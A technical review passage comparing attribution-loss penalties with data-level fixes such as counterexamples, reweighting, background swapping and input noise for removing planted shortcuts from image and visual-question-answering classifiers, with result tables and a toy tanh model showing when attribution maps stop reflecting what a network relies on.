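Sentiment classifiers have no planted shortcut, so nobody could test whether the network had stopped using one. Friedrich and colleagues could test this in 2022, when they compared six repairs on images of digits and clothing with grey squares in the corners as the planted shortcut. Four of the repairs penalise attribution to the square, each with a different explainer. A fifth rewards Grad-CAM weight on the digit or garment. The sixth adds counterexamples with randomised squares and has no attribution loss.

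Each map's "wrong reason" score is the percentage of the square's pixels that are active. The measure drops negative values, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and counts a pixel as active if it exceeds a threshold, which can be the average over all the maps. A score of 0 means that no pixel in the square exceeds the threshold, though some may still have small values.

The paper abbreviates input gradients as "IG", which in most other work stands for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients were added only in a follow-up, *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023). XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, the practice of correcting a model through its explanations. The table shows both papers' results on the decoy digits.

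| | Untreated | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with random squares | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| Wrong-reason score, input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| Wrong-reason score, integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Wrong-reason score, LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |

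A network trained on digits without squares scores 98.8% on the same test, so the gradient penalty and the counterexamples both removed nearly all the harm. On Grad-CAM, the two methods' scores differ by less than the spread between runs. On LIME, the gradient penalty does slightly better, by 4.8 points. The clearest difference in the original paper is on input gradients, the guided explainer, where the score is exactly zero with the penalty and 7.3 with the counterexamples.

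The counterexample column gives a baseline for how far each score falls when a network stops depending on the squares without being trained on its attribution maps. On input gradients, the penalised network scored 0.0, compared with 7.3 for the counterexample network, but was no more accurate. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty scored 1.5 on Grad-CAM, compared with 14.7 for the counterexample network, and was slightly less accurate.

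Integrated gradients give reason to doubt that every held-out explainer is suitable for auditing. They were not used in training, yet their score also fell to 0.0 under the gradient penalty, compared with 19.0 with counterexamples. Both networks cope equally well with random squares, so the difference in scores can't reveal much about their reliance on the shortcut. Integrated gradients are sums of input gradients, so a penalty on input gradients may well affect both. In the tanh example, integrated gradients would have exposed a surviving shortcut. Here, little of the shortcut seems to have survived, so the result doesn't show whether they would have detected it.

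The LIME scores are also hard to interpret because LIME may give the corners some weight in any network. The follow-up takes scores like 32.1 as a sign that the penalised network still relies on the wrong reasons, but the network's accuracy with random squares makes that unlikely. The tables don't include the wrong-reason score of a network trained without squares, which would be the obvious control.

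On decoy clothing, the Grad-CAM penalty gave the cleanest Grad-CAM map but one of the poorer repairs. Its Grad-CAM score was 4.6, compared with 24.2 for the gradient penalty and 24.4 for counterexamples. Its accuracy with random squares was 78.6%, compared with 89.4% and 87.7%, so a developer who picked the network with the cleanest map would have picked the least accurate of these three. Some of the shortfall may be unrelated to the squares. Accuracy on the training images also fell, to 90.2%, which suggests that the penalty damaged the network more generally.

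The reward for looking at the object produced mismatches in both directions. On digits it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, although the Grad-CAM score in the corner went up, from 38.7 to 46.8. On clothing it lowered the Grad-CAM score from 34.8 to 27.8 and left accuracy at 58.2%, the same as for an untreated network. (The weight on the reward was 1,000 for digits and only 0.1 for clothing, which may explain why it did so little there.)

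### Skin lesions and a clean Grad-CAM map

The same six repairs did much less on the skin-lesion photographs, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. Friedrich and colleagues built two test sets with the same malignant images. In one, all the benign images have patches, and in the other none do. A network that uses the patches should do better on the set with patches.

| | Untreated | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Counterexamples |
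| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong-reason score, input gradients | 33.2 | 16.6 | 11.9 | 32.7 |
| Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | 35.2 | 27.4 | 0.9 | 36.6 |
| Wrong-reason score, LIME | 63.6 | 58.9 | 34.7 | 61.5 |
| Accuracy, no patches | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Accuracy, patches on benign images | 93.0 | 94.2 | 92.3 | 92.6 |

The Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 35.2 to 0.9. Accuracy on images without patches stayed at 88.4%, and the accuracy advantage on images with patches shrank only from 4.6 points to 3.9. The input-gradient penalty halved the guided score, but the accuracy advantage grew to 6.1 points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude from these accuracy gaps that the networks still use the patches to some extent.

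They still count the lower wrong-reason scores as a success and proof that the methods are useful even where accuracy doesn't improve. That holds only if the maps still describe the network after training has optimised them. If they don't, a score of 0.9 with a nearly unchanged gap is what we would expect from a hidden shortcut. The gap is an imperfect measure too, since it may partly reflect easier lesions. Painting over the patches or pasting them beside cancers, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have measured the network's reliance on them much more directly.

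A held-out explainer would not have settled how much the network still relied on the patches either. Under the Grad-CAM penalty, the LIME score fell by almost half and the input-gradient score by nearly two thirds, so an auditor who trusted those maps would also have concluded that this reliance was much lower.

Counterexamples also failed on these photographs, where the gap grew from 4.6 points to 5.1. But the network's maps hardly changed, with a Grad-CAM score of 36.6 against 35.2 for the untreated network. Anyone who looked at a map after that repair would still have seen the patch.

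### The dark corners

The maps could still help find other shortcuts after attribution training. Friedrich and colleagues noticed dark corners in some lesion photographs, and these corners appeared in a Grad-CAM map of a network trained with the input-gradient penalty on the patches. Because the corners were a possible shortcut, the researchers left the skin-lesion data out of their remaining experiments.

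The mask covered only the patches, so the loss did not directly affect the map's values in the corners. This limits the damage such a penalty does to an audit, because a highlighted region outside the mask can still be good evidence. A loss that compares the whole map with a human mask, as in the sentiment experiments, directly affects every region of the map.

The corners also show a risk of the repair itself, since a network that loses one shortcut may start using another. Friedrich and colleagues make this point about penalties in general, and they found that rewarding attention to the lesion gave better-looking maps. However, they judged the corners only by eye and didn't test whether covering them changed the diagnosis.

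### What counterexamples cost in annotations

The gradient penalty's main practical advantage was that it needed few masks. On the decoy images, masks for a few dozen of the 60,000 training images were enough for it to overcome the squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more masks, the most of any of the six methods. Each mask produces only one corrected copy, and the original image stays in the training set with its square, so a few dozen copies barely weaken the correlation between square and label.

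Incomplete masks also hurt counterexamples more than the gradient penalty. When the masks covered only half of each square, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy on digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 with complete masks. The gain from counterexamples fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because half of every square remained in the corrected copies and still indicated the label. On clothing, the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 points to 3.4.

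The order reverses for computing time. Training on the digits took 96 seconds without a repair, 178 with counterexamples, which double the data, and 492 with the gradient penalty. A developer who already has a rule for locating the square can make masks with almost no effort and counterexamples easily. If a dermatologist has to draw every mask, it matters much more that the penalty needs fewer of them.

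### When random masks work as well

If an attribution loss helps because the mask marks what the network should use, a meaningless mask should not help. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about a picture. The shortcut is to guess the answer from the question's wording. Their test set has a different distribution of answers from the training set, so guesses that work in training fail on it.

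Shrestha and colleagues examined two attribution losses. HINT trains the network to rank image regions by gradient in the order people rank them by importance. SCR penalises the network when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. With human masks, test accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% for HINT and 49.1% for SCR. With inverted masks, which marked the irrelevant regions, accuracy was 48.0% and 49.2%. Random masks did equally well, even when new ones were drawn at every pass through the data.

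Any two versions of HINT, whichever masks they had trained on, were also both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the test questions. Human masks led to somewhat better gradient maps than the other masks did, but they didn't improve accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues noticed that training accuracy had dropped from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. They suspected that the losses helped by making the network fit the training answers less closely, which partly weakened the associations it had learned between questions and their usual answers. To check, they removed the masks and gradients and added a term that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This reached 48.9%. All these methods lowered accuracy on a version of the data where the usual answers stay the same between training and testing.

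Quintin guesses instead that random masks work by shrinking the network's gradients overall, which makes its output smoother. This would fit the experiments in which gradient penalties smoothed a network everywhere. But the term that pushes all answers towards zero doesn't involve input gradients, so in this case smoothness isn't needed to explain the gain.

In the first of two serious replies to the random-mask result, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the human masks in such experiments were often wrong. The networks receive a list of detected objects rather than pixels, and a mask can't direct a network to an object the detector missed. In their data, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed for an answer. They added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions whose relevant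 objects were all present, with a shifted distribution of answers. With these corrections, HINT improved accuracy by 1.6 points over an unguided network given the same inputs, whereas without them it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found a method for which the masks clearly matter. On questions about computer-generated scenes with a shifted distribution of answers, accuracy was 36.8% for the unguided network, 43.8% with human masks and 33.3% with random ones. VisFIS combines attribution losses with changes to the data, such as hiding unimportant objects while keeping the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the attribution loss. But rewarding agreement between the map and the mask alone added 4.8 points.

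Maps from held-out explainers are a poor guide to which network is best. The full VisFIS network had the highest accuracy, but its maps agreed with the human masks less than the unguided network's did (22.7 against 28.8 on a rank correlation measure). For individual predictions, Ying and colleagues found that plausible maps went with correct answers when the maps also had high fidelity, but that plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy when fidelity was low.

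The decoy images give a cleaner test because their masks mark the shortcut itself. Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks over a small rectangle that touched neither the digit nor the square. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points on digits with these masks, compared with 19.9 with correct ones, and the gains varied so much between runs that 3.3 may be noise. So the penalty needed a mask that marked the square. Another of the six methods, which penalises a measure called contextual decomposition, gained 17.8 points with the meaningless masks and 18.2 with the correct ones. Friedrich and colleagues therefore doubt its reliability.

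These results differ partly because the masks contain different information. In visual question answering, the shortcut is in the question but the mask is on the picture, so the mask doesn't identify the shortcut, and anything that makes the network rely less on the usual answers may help. In the decoy images, the mask covers the shortcut, and a penalty in the right place removes most of the network's reliance on it. The sentiment classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues look more like the question-answering networks. Guiding their attention raised average F1 on long film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs did badly, but the DecompX maps showed no sign of greater reliance on the marked words. A gain in accuracy after attribution training is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to use what people marked, unless the same loss with random masks produces no such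 gain.

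## What data-level fixes do to the model and to its map

A data-level fix can change an attribution map only by changing what the network computes, because the loss doesn't include the map. These fixes differ in how strongly they discourage the network from using the shortcut, and some barely discourage it.

### Covering the shortcut

The simplest fix takes an image and a mask and overwrites part of the image. The developer can overwrite the coloured square, or keep the garment and overwrite everything else. Ying and colleagues' VisFIS does the latter. If x<sub>e</sub> is the input with every feature outside the human mask e replaced by a fixed value, they add this term to the ordinary classification loss:

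$$L_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x_e),\, y\big)$$

The term is small when the network can identify the coat from the coat alone. It relies on the marked features being enough to determine the label, and on the replacement value not revealing the label.

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, apply the same idea to photographs, filling the background with random values, shuffled pixels or pieces of other photographs. They also train on the opposite edit, cutting out the object and filling the hole. For these images they add −log(1 − P(y)) to the loss, where P(y) is the probability of the original class. This penalizes the network for predicting "bird" after the bird has been removed from a forest scene. Ying and colleagues instead train the network to give all classes equal probability when the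 object is missing, which Chang and colleagues had tried and found to work poorly against background shortcuts.

One advantage of drawing a mask around the object instead of the shortcut is that the developer doesn't have to know which part of the background predicts the label, as long as the shortcut is outside the object.

### Changing the shortcut and keeping the label

A counterfactual pair might be a coat with a red square and the same coat with a blue one, both labelled "coat". The classification loss is low on both only if the network gives the right answer with either colour. This assumes that changing the colour does not change the true label.

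Friedrich and colleagues list three ways to make such counterexamples: randomise the marked region, give it some other value, or copy it from another training image of the same class. Copying within the class is a poor choice against a shortcut, because if 95% of coats have red squares, a square from another coat will nearly always be red too.

The loss can also penalise the difference between the network's output probabilities on two versions of an input that have the same important features but different unimportant ones. Ying and colleagues tested such a term, which needs no attribution map. In their tuning experiments, an attribution penalty with the same purpose did better, so VisFIS uses that instead.

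Swapping whole backgrounds is more complicated. The procedure in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) starts with a small set of images in which people have marked the patches that belong to the object. For Waterbirds, a standard data set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, 287 marked images, about 5% of the training data, were enough. A second network learns from these to separate object from background in the other images, and an image generator fills the holes left by removing the birds. At each training step, the procedure pastes a bird onto a background chosen regardless of the bird's class.

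An edit can also break the correlation by changing the label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) sorts images by whether they contain the target object, the shortcut object, both, or neither. If the task is to detect tennis rackets and people are the shortcut, painting the racket out of a photograph of a player gives an image with a person and the label "no racket".

### Reweighting the examples that disagree

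Training sets usually already contain some images that break the correlation. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight. To balance the four groups, each waterbird on land needs about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. After that, the background predicts nothing about the class in the weighted data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

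$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big]$$

A network that reads the background does very badly on waterbirds on land, so this objective stays high until the network learns a better cue. Both methods need group labels. Others do without them by first training an ordinary network, then giving more weight to the images it gets wrong. If that network relies on the background, those will mostly be images where the background doesn't match the label.

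Reweighting can't supply examples of a group that is missing from the training data. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the two small groups from training, group DRO's accuracy on its worst test group fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, while background swapping still worked. Heo and colleagues raise the same concern about medical images, where there may not be enough examples of each combination. Reweighting can also fail when a group is very small, because a large network can memorise 56 images, and their loss is then close to zero at any weight. The network can go on using the background for everything else.

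### The tanh model under each fix

In the tanh example, a square of colour s (+1 for red, −1 for blue) adds g(s) = a·tanh(ks)/tanh(k) to the logit. Here a is how much the network relies on the colour, and k is how abruptly the response changes between the colours.

To keep the algebra short, suppose the network trains on squared error instead, with a target y of +1 for "coat" and −1 for "not coat". Let r be the part of the target that the rest of the network fails to predict. Every training square is red or blue, so g(s) = as on every training image, for any k. The average error is then

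$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - as)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2a\,\mathbb{E}[rs] + a^2$$

The middle term is the reward for using the shortcut. It is large when the colour agrees with what the garment features miss. If the developer draws s at random, independently of everything else in the image, the middle term vanishes. If the rest of the network predicts perfectly, r is zero and only a² remains. Since k does not appear in this error, the network can lower it only by shrinking a.

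The maps then change with the model. At any fixed *k*, the gradient, the integrated gradient from the midpoint and the effect of flipping the colour are all proportional to *a*, so reducing *a* to a tenth of its value reduces all three by the same factor.

The following table shows each fix applied at the start of training, when the garment features still predict nothing and r = y. The colour matches the label in 95% of the original images.

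| Training images | Average squared error | Best value of a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 1 − 1.8a + a² | 0.9 |
| Originals plus a copy of each with a random colour | 1 − 0.9a + a² | 0.45 |
| Originals plus a copy of each with the other colour | 1 + a² | 0 |
| Random colours only | 1 + a² | 0 |
| Originals, with mismatched images weighted 19 times | 1 + a² | 0 |
| Originals plus a copy of each with a grey square (s = 0) | 1 − 0.9a + 0.5a² | 0.9 |
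| Grey squares only | 1 | any |

Flipping the colour in each copy removes all of the reward for using the shortcut, while randomising it removes only half, because the originals stay in the data. Randomised copies can still work, as they did on the decoy digits. As the network learns the legitimate features, r shrinks, and the reward for using the square shrinks with it.

Covering the square with grey does not push the network to shrink a, because at s = 0 the response g is zero for every a. If a developer further trains a network that already reads the square, using covered images alone, only the routine penalty on large weights would reduce its reliance. When squares reappear after training, the old response returns, and a map that still highlights the corner is accurate. Training on originals and covered copies together can reduce a, but only indirectly. The covered copies make the network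 learn the garment, which shrinks r, and the a² term from the originals then pulls a down. This may be how the foreground-only training that Dembinsky and colleagues tested reduced reliance on patches.

### In what sense the map stays independent

In the tanh model, a successful data-level fix changes every map that showed the shortcut, although people sometimes describe such fixes as leaving the map unchanged.

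Apart from the routine penalty on weights, the loss in a data-level fix depends only on the network's outputs on the training images. Two networks with the same outputs on those images therefore have the same loss, however different their maps are. With only red and blue squares, for example, a network with k = 1 has the same loss as one with k = 5. An attribution loss favours k = 5, whose gradient map is nearly blank. A data-level fix can make the map cleaner only as a side effect of changing the outputs.

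This is much weaker than saying that the map will be accurate. The optimiser still arrives at one of the networks with equal loss, and the explainer's map of that network may be inaccurate. If k was 5 before the repair, the gradient map would be nearly blank both before and after. The independence also disappears if the developer repairs twenty networks and keeps the one with the cleanest map.

Sometimes the map changes much less than the behaviour. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tested a method that edits a network's internal activations instead of pixels. It finds the direction in the activations that separates images with an artefact from images without it, then shifts every image's activations along that direction during further training, as if all the images had the artefact. In one network, accuracy on skin-lesion images with inserted text rose from 30.2%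 to 79.4%, while the share of attribution on the text hardly changed (63.9% before, 65.6% after).

Pahde and colleagues suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other strategies without penalising its use of the artefact. The reason is similar in the tanh model. If s is +1 in every training image, g(s) is a constant, and the network can subtract it elsewhere without reducing a. The warning in the map also had some basis, since an auditor who followed it up would have found that accuracy with the text was still eight points below accuracy on the original images.

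### Small noise acts like a gradient penalty

Networks with k = 1 and k = 5 tie only because no training square has a colour close to red without being red. Suppose the developer adds a little random noise ε to the square, with mean zero and variance σ². For small noise,

$$f(s+\varepsilon) \approx f(s) + \varepsilon f'(s)$$

If the network predicts the target correctly without noise, so that f(s) = y, the average squared error with noise is

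$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] \approx \sigma^2 f'(s)^2$$

This is a penalty on the squared input gradient, with σ² acting as λ. Bishop showed in 1995 that input noise amounts to an extra penalty term, according to *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011). Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, derive the gradient penalty with a factor of σ²/2, which corresponds to halving the squared error. They also show that noise confined to certain directions penalises the gradient only in those directions. Adding noise only to the corner of an image therefore has roughly the same effect as the attribution loss of Ross and colleagues with a mask over that corner, but it doesn't require computing a map.

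The most serious objection to a sharp line between the two kinds of fix is that adding noise changes only the data, yet gives the optimiser almost the same gradient as an attribution loss. The optimiser can then respond in the same way, by raising k. The next table shows the average squared change in the network's logit for different edits to a red square.

| Edit to the red square | k = 1 | k = 5 |
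| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.003a² | 0.00000004a² |
| Noise with σ = 1 | 0.50a² | 0.55a² |
| Random choice of red or blue | 2a² | 2a² |

(The last row is 2a² rather than a² because it measures the change from the network's answer on the red square, not the error of a network whose other features predict perfectly.)

At k = 5, small noise barely raises the network's loss, even though the network still relies on the colour. Noise with σ = 1 often carries the square past the midpoint between red and blue, where the response reverses, so a high k no longer keeps the loss low. Replacing the colour outright measures the change that a user of the classifier cares about. The argument for data-level fixes therefore applies to edits that cover the range of values the shortcut takes in practice, not to small perturbations.

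Even large noise on a shortcut can fail to suppress it if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, because the network can average the noise away. Heo and colleagues consider a case with D shortcut pixels, each equal to the target, and one legitimate feature that equals the target plus an error of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each shortcut pixel, the best linear predictor gives each of them a weight of 1/(D + K) and the legitimate feature K/(D + K). For a square of 16 pixels and K = 4, the shortcut gets 80% of the weight. If one random shift of the same variance moved all 16 pixels together, the same calculation would give the shortcut only 20%.

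Heo and colleagues prefer to train on the worst-case change to the masked region within a set range, which mostly beat averaging over noise in their experiments. One version searches for that change by following gradients. They note that this search has no guarantee, and it might miss the other colour at k = 5 because it starts where the gradient is almost zero. Another version computes bounds on the output over the whole range of inputs, so it doesn't depend on the gradient at the starting point, but it works poorly on large networks.

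### When an edit leaves a trace

Every edit needs a boundary between the shortcut and the evidence. A colour cast over the whole image has none, and in experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, foreground-only training helped much less with it. Even a local artefact can overlap the evidence, as when a plaster covers part of a lesion.

Sometimes the shortcut is a property of an object, such as its size, rather than its presence. Pahde and colleagues found that networks trained to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays used the "L" that radiologists place beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The data set scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks bigger beside a younger child's hand. If a developer covered each letter with a grey box just large enough to hide it, the size of the box would still indicate the child's age.

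The edit can become a shortcut. In the skin-lesion data, only benign images need skin painted over a patch. If the painting leaves any visible trace, that trace predicts "benign" as reliably as the patch did. A developer can avoid this by painting similar areas in the malignant images at the same rate.

Chang and colleagues ran into two versions of the problem. When they removed an object along its exact outline, the shape of the hole still showed what the object had been, so they removed rectangles instead. They also tried filling the hole with repeated tiles of background. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost unchanged (81.9%, against 82.0% without the edit), but it fell from 71.0% to 58.8% on test images whose background was also tiled and came from another photograph of the same class. The network had probably learned that tiling means the object is gone, which is true only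 of the edited training images.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise outside the object during training and found that networks overfitted to the noise, which lowered their accuracy on clean images. Leaving the noise out of a random half of the training batches gave a better balance.

More realistic edits reduce these traces but don't remove the whole problem. Classifiers trained on the generated images of *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) did not rely on the planted colours and textures in variants of handwritten digits, but they still depended somewhat on the background in natural photographs. Background swapping can fail if the network that separates objects from scenes includes too much of the area around the object. Every waterbird then keeps a rim of water on its new background, and the classifier can still use that water as a shortcut.

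### Finding a shortcut nobody listed

An edit usually leaves its trace in the region the developer marked, where an attribution loss would push the scores towards zero. With a data-level fix, nothing in training favours a network that responds to the trace without the explainer showing it. If the network has learned to use painted skin, the map may highlight it, about as reliably as it would highlight a shortcut in any network trained on labels alone. An auditor who sees the highlight can then paint skin onto other images to test whether the network responds to it.

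Maps have exposed shortcuts that nobody was looking for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work that found recurring "Clever Hans" strategies by clustering the maps of many images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Pahde and colleagues used the same clustering on skin lesions, and the images with plasters formed their own group. The clustering didn't reveal the letter "L" in the X-rays, which they found by inspecting what individual parts of the network responded to.

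They then penalised the network's input gradients on the plasters, and the cluster disappeared. Accuracy on images with a pasted plaster rose only from 72.6% to 74.6%, still about five points below accuracy on the original images. Some of that gap may exist because plasters cover part of the lesion. But if the network was still using plasters, the clustering that first revealed them no longer showed it.

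## The two fixes compared on controlled shortcuts

Friedrich and colleagues always used a small square as the planted shortcut when they compared attribution losses with counterexamples. In their November 2026 study, Dembinsky and colleagues varied the type and strength of the shortcut, and applied both kinds of fix to the same networks. They measured behaviour and attribution maps separately, so they could detect a repair that improved only one.

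### One garment, three shortcuts

The clothing images combine garments from Fashion-MNIST with photographs from CIFAR-10, two public sets of small pictures in ten classes each. The shortcut is either the coloured patch in the corner, the subject of the background photograph (for example, coats usually appear in front of ships), or a colour cast, which is a tint over the whole image. It matches the garment's class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, compared with 0.1 by chance.

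The researchers trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch. They also used a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into small tiles and uses attention to relate them. Each data set had 20,000 training images, and the researchers repeated every repair with five random seeds.

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted in the garments themselves, so they had an exact mask for every image. Few real data sets come with masks this good, and real shortcuts are rarely this well defined. The researchers therefore want to see the comparison repeated on natural shortcuts, especially in medical imaging.

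### Two objectives for the input and two for the map

The four training objectives come from VisFIS, the method that Ying and colleagues developed for visual question answering. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the input. Sufficiency is the L<sub>Suff</sub> term already described, which trains the network on the garment alone, here on a plain background of average colour. For Uncertainty, a circle of that colour hides the garment without revealing its outline. If x<sub>u</sub> is the resulting image, the loss is

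$$L_{\text{Unc}} = \text{KL}\big(f(x_u),\,\text{Uniform}\big)$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the loss is smallest when the network gives all ten classes equal probability. Neither objective computes an attribution map, so both are data-level fixes.

Invariance and Alignment are attribution losses. Both use the absolute input gradient as a saliency map, scaled so that its scores ξ<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. The mask E<sub>i</sub> is 1 on the garment and 0 elsewhere.

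$$L_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_i \xi_i\,(1 - E_i) \qquad L_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(\xi, E)$$

Invariance penalises the share of the map that lies outside the garment. Alignment rewards a map shaped like the mask.

The scaling also lets a network lower the loss without becoming less sensitive to the patch. Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradients in the marked region, but Invariance penalises only their share of the total. Suppose the gradients add up to 3 on the patch, 2 on the garment and zero elsewhere, so the loss is 3/5, or 60%. If the network becomes ten times as sensitive to the garment's pixels and its response to the patch stays the same, the loss falls to 3/23, or 13%.

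### What VisFIS had found

The table shows results from Ying and colleagues, who tested the objectives on questions about computer-generated scenes, with detected objects as the input. "Relevant" objects are those a person would need to answer the question, and "top" objects are those that score highest on the network's map. All values are percentages except plausibility, which is a rank correlation times 100.

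| Objective | Accuracy, shifted answers | Accuracy, relevant objects only | Confidence, irrelevant objects only | Plausibility | Confidence lost without top objects | Confidence lost with only top objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.8 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 34.7 |
| Sufficiency, random objects kept | 39.1 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 17.3 | 22.5 | −5.3 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 16.3 | 26.5 | −6.7 |
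| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 41.7 | 73.5 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 45.3 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 48.2 | 35.8 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 37.2 | 35.2 | 26.9 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 | 29.5 | −0.3 |

Each of the four objectives improved accuracy on its own, and combining them worked best, with a gain of 7.0 points. The four separate gains add up to 12.5 points, so their effects partly overlapped. Alignment, an attribution loss, was the best single objective. On a stronger network that already scored 73.8%, the full method added only 1.1 points.

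Ying and colleagues also replaced the human masks with random ones for one objective at a time. Random masks eliminated the gain when used for Sufficiency (36.7%) but did no harm when used for Invariance (44.2%). The Invariance term may therefore depend little on what people had marked.

### Accuracy when the shortcut stops helping

On the clothing images, the order was different: the data-level objectives brought average gains of up to 4.8 percentage points, and the attribution losses at most 1.6, when Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts. Sufficiency was the most effective objective, and combining all four did not reliably beat using it alone. The researchers conclude that the gains from the VisFIS objectives don't simply add up, but they reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, which may have limited the combination's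 accuracy.

The two tasks may differ in what the network needs to learn. In visual question answering, a mask also identifies which of several objects the question is about, and the network can learn this through Alignment. Each clothing image contains only one garment, so the network doesn't have to choose between objects.

Sufficiency helped most with patches and many of the backgrounds, because the plain background removes both. It helped less with colour casts, because the garment keeps its tint and a network can still use it. This is a weakness of covering the background rather than of data-level fixes in general. Adding copies of each garment in several random tints would target the colour cast directly, but the study did not include this.

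For each repair, the researchers tried five values of the weight λ, which sets the repair's strength, from 0.05 to 1. They reported the one with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut images. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose λ this way, because they would have no such images. Choosing the best of five values also inflates the gains. Suppose an objective has no effect and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The average of five runs then has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and the best of five such averages will show an apparent gain of about 0.5 points on average. Every objective had the same five tries, so the ranking of the objectives is more reliable than the sizes of their gains. Still, luck could account for a larger share of a 1.6-point gain than of a 4.8-point gain.

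The attribution losses may also have been too weak. Ross and colleagues recommended making the penalty about as large as the classification loss, but here the Invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller, especially in the transformer. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ changed the maps and that larger values added little. That is a good answer for the maps, but a heavier penalty might still have changed the behaviour, as seems to have happened when Ferreira and colleagues forced the attribution loss on rollout below a fixed bound.

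### Showing the network only the garment or only the shortcut

To measure what each network relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed it the garment on a plain background, then the shortcut without the garment. In the shortcut-only images, the shortcut always matches the label, so a network that follows it perfectly scores 100%.

The unrepaired ResNet18 did better with the patch alone than with the garment alone, even when the patch had matched only half of the training images. With backgrounds and colour casts, the model relied more on the garment at low shortcut strengths and more on the shortcut at high ones. Sufficiency increased reliance on the garment most reliably, especially for patches and strong background shortcuts. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

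A high shortcut-only score is weaker evidence that a network relies on the patch than it seems, because a network could score 100% and still classify by the garment whenever one is visible. If the patch matches the class half the time, each of the other nine classes has a probability of about 5.6%. The patch's class is then nine times as likely as any other, so naming it is the best answer when there is no garment in view.

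The same problem arises in natural language inference (NLI), where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another. In Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, a network given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, which suggested that networks given both might be ignoring the first. The researchers then rewrote the first sentence in 300 such pairs so that the correct answer changed. A network given both sentences got 73% of the rewritten pairs right, so it was mostly using the first sentence even though it could have ignored it.

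Foreground-only images have a different flaw, which is that Sufficiency trains on exactly these images. A better score on them therefore partly reflects direct training, much like a clean map after an attribution loss. The VisFIS results suggest how large this effect can be. Training on inputs that kept random objects, without using human masks, raised accuracy on the relevant objects alone from 48.8% to 73.6%, nearly as much as using the masks did. Most of that gain must come from the model getting used to inputs with parts missing.

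Uncertainty produced the opposite distortion. It cut the network's confidence on irrelevant objects from 55.2% to 4.2%, but this overstates the repair, because accuracy on the relevant objects alone also fell, to 10.8%. The network had apparently learned to give low confidence whenever objects were missing. On the clothing images, Dembinsky and colleagues similarly found that Uncertainty often lowered accuracy on both the shortcut and the garment.

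Convolutional networks tend to perform poorly on images with blanked-out regions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 shifted towards predictions such as "crossword puzzle", even when the missing parts were unimportant. Training with half of each image removed made the network's predictions much more stable. An untreated network may therefore do poorly on a garment with a plain background because the image is unlike its training images, rather than because the network relies on the patch.

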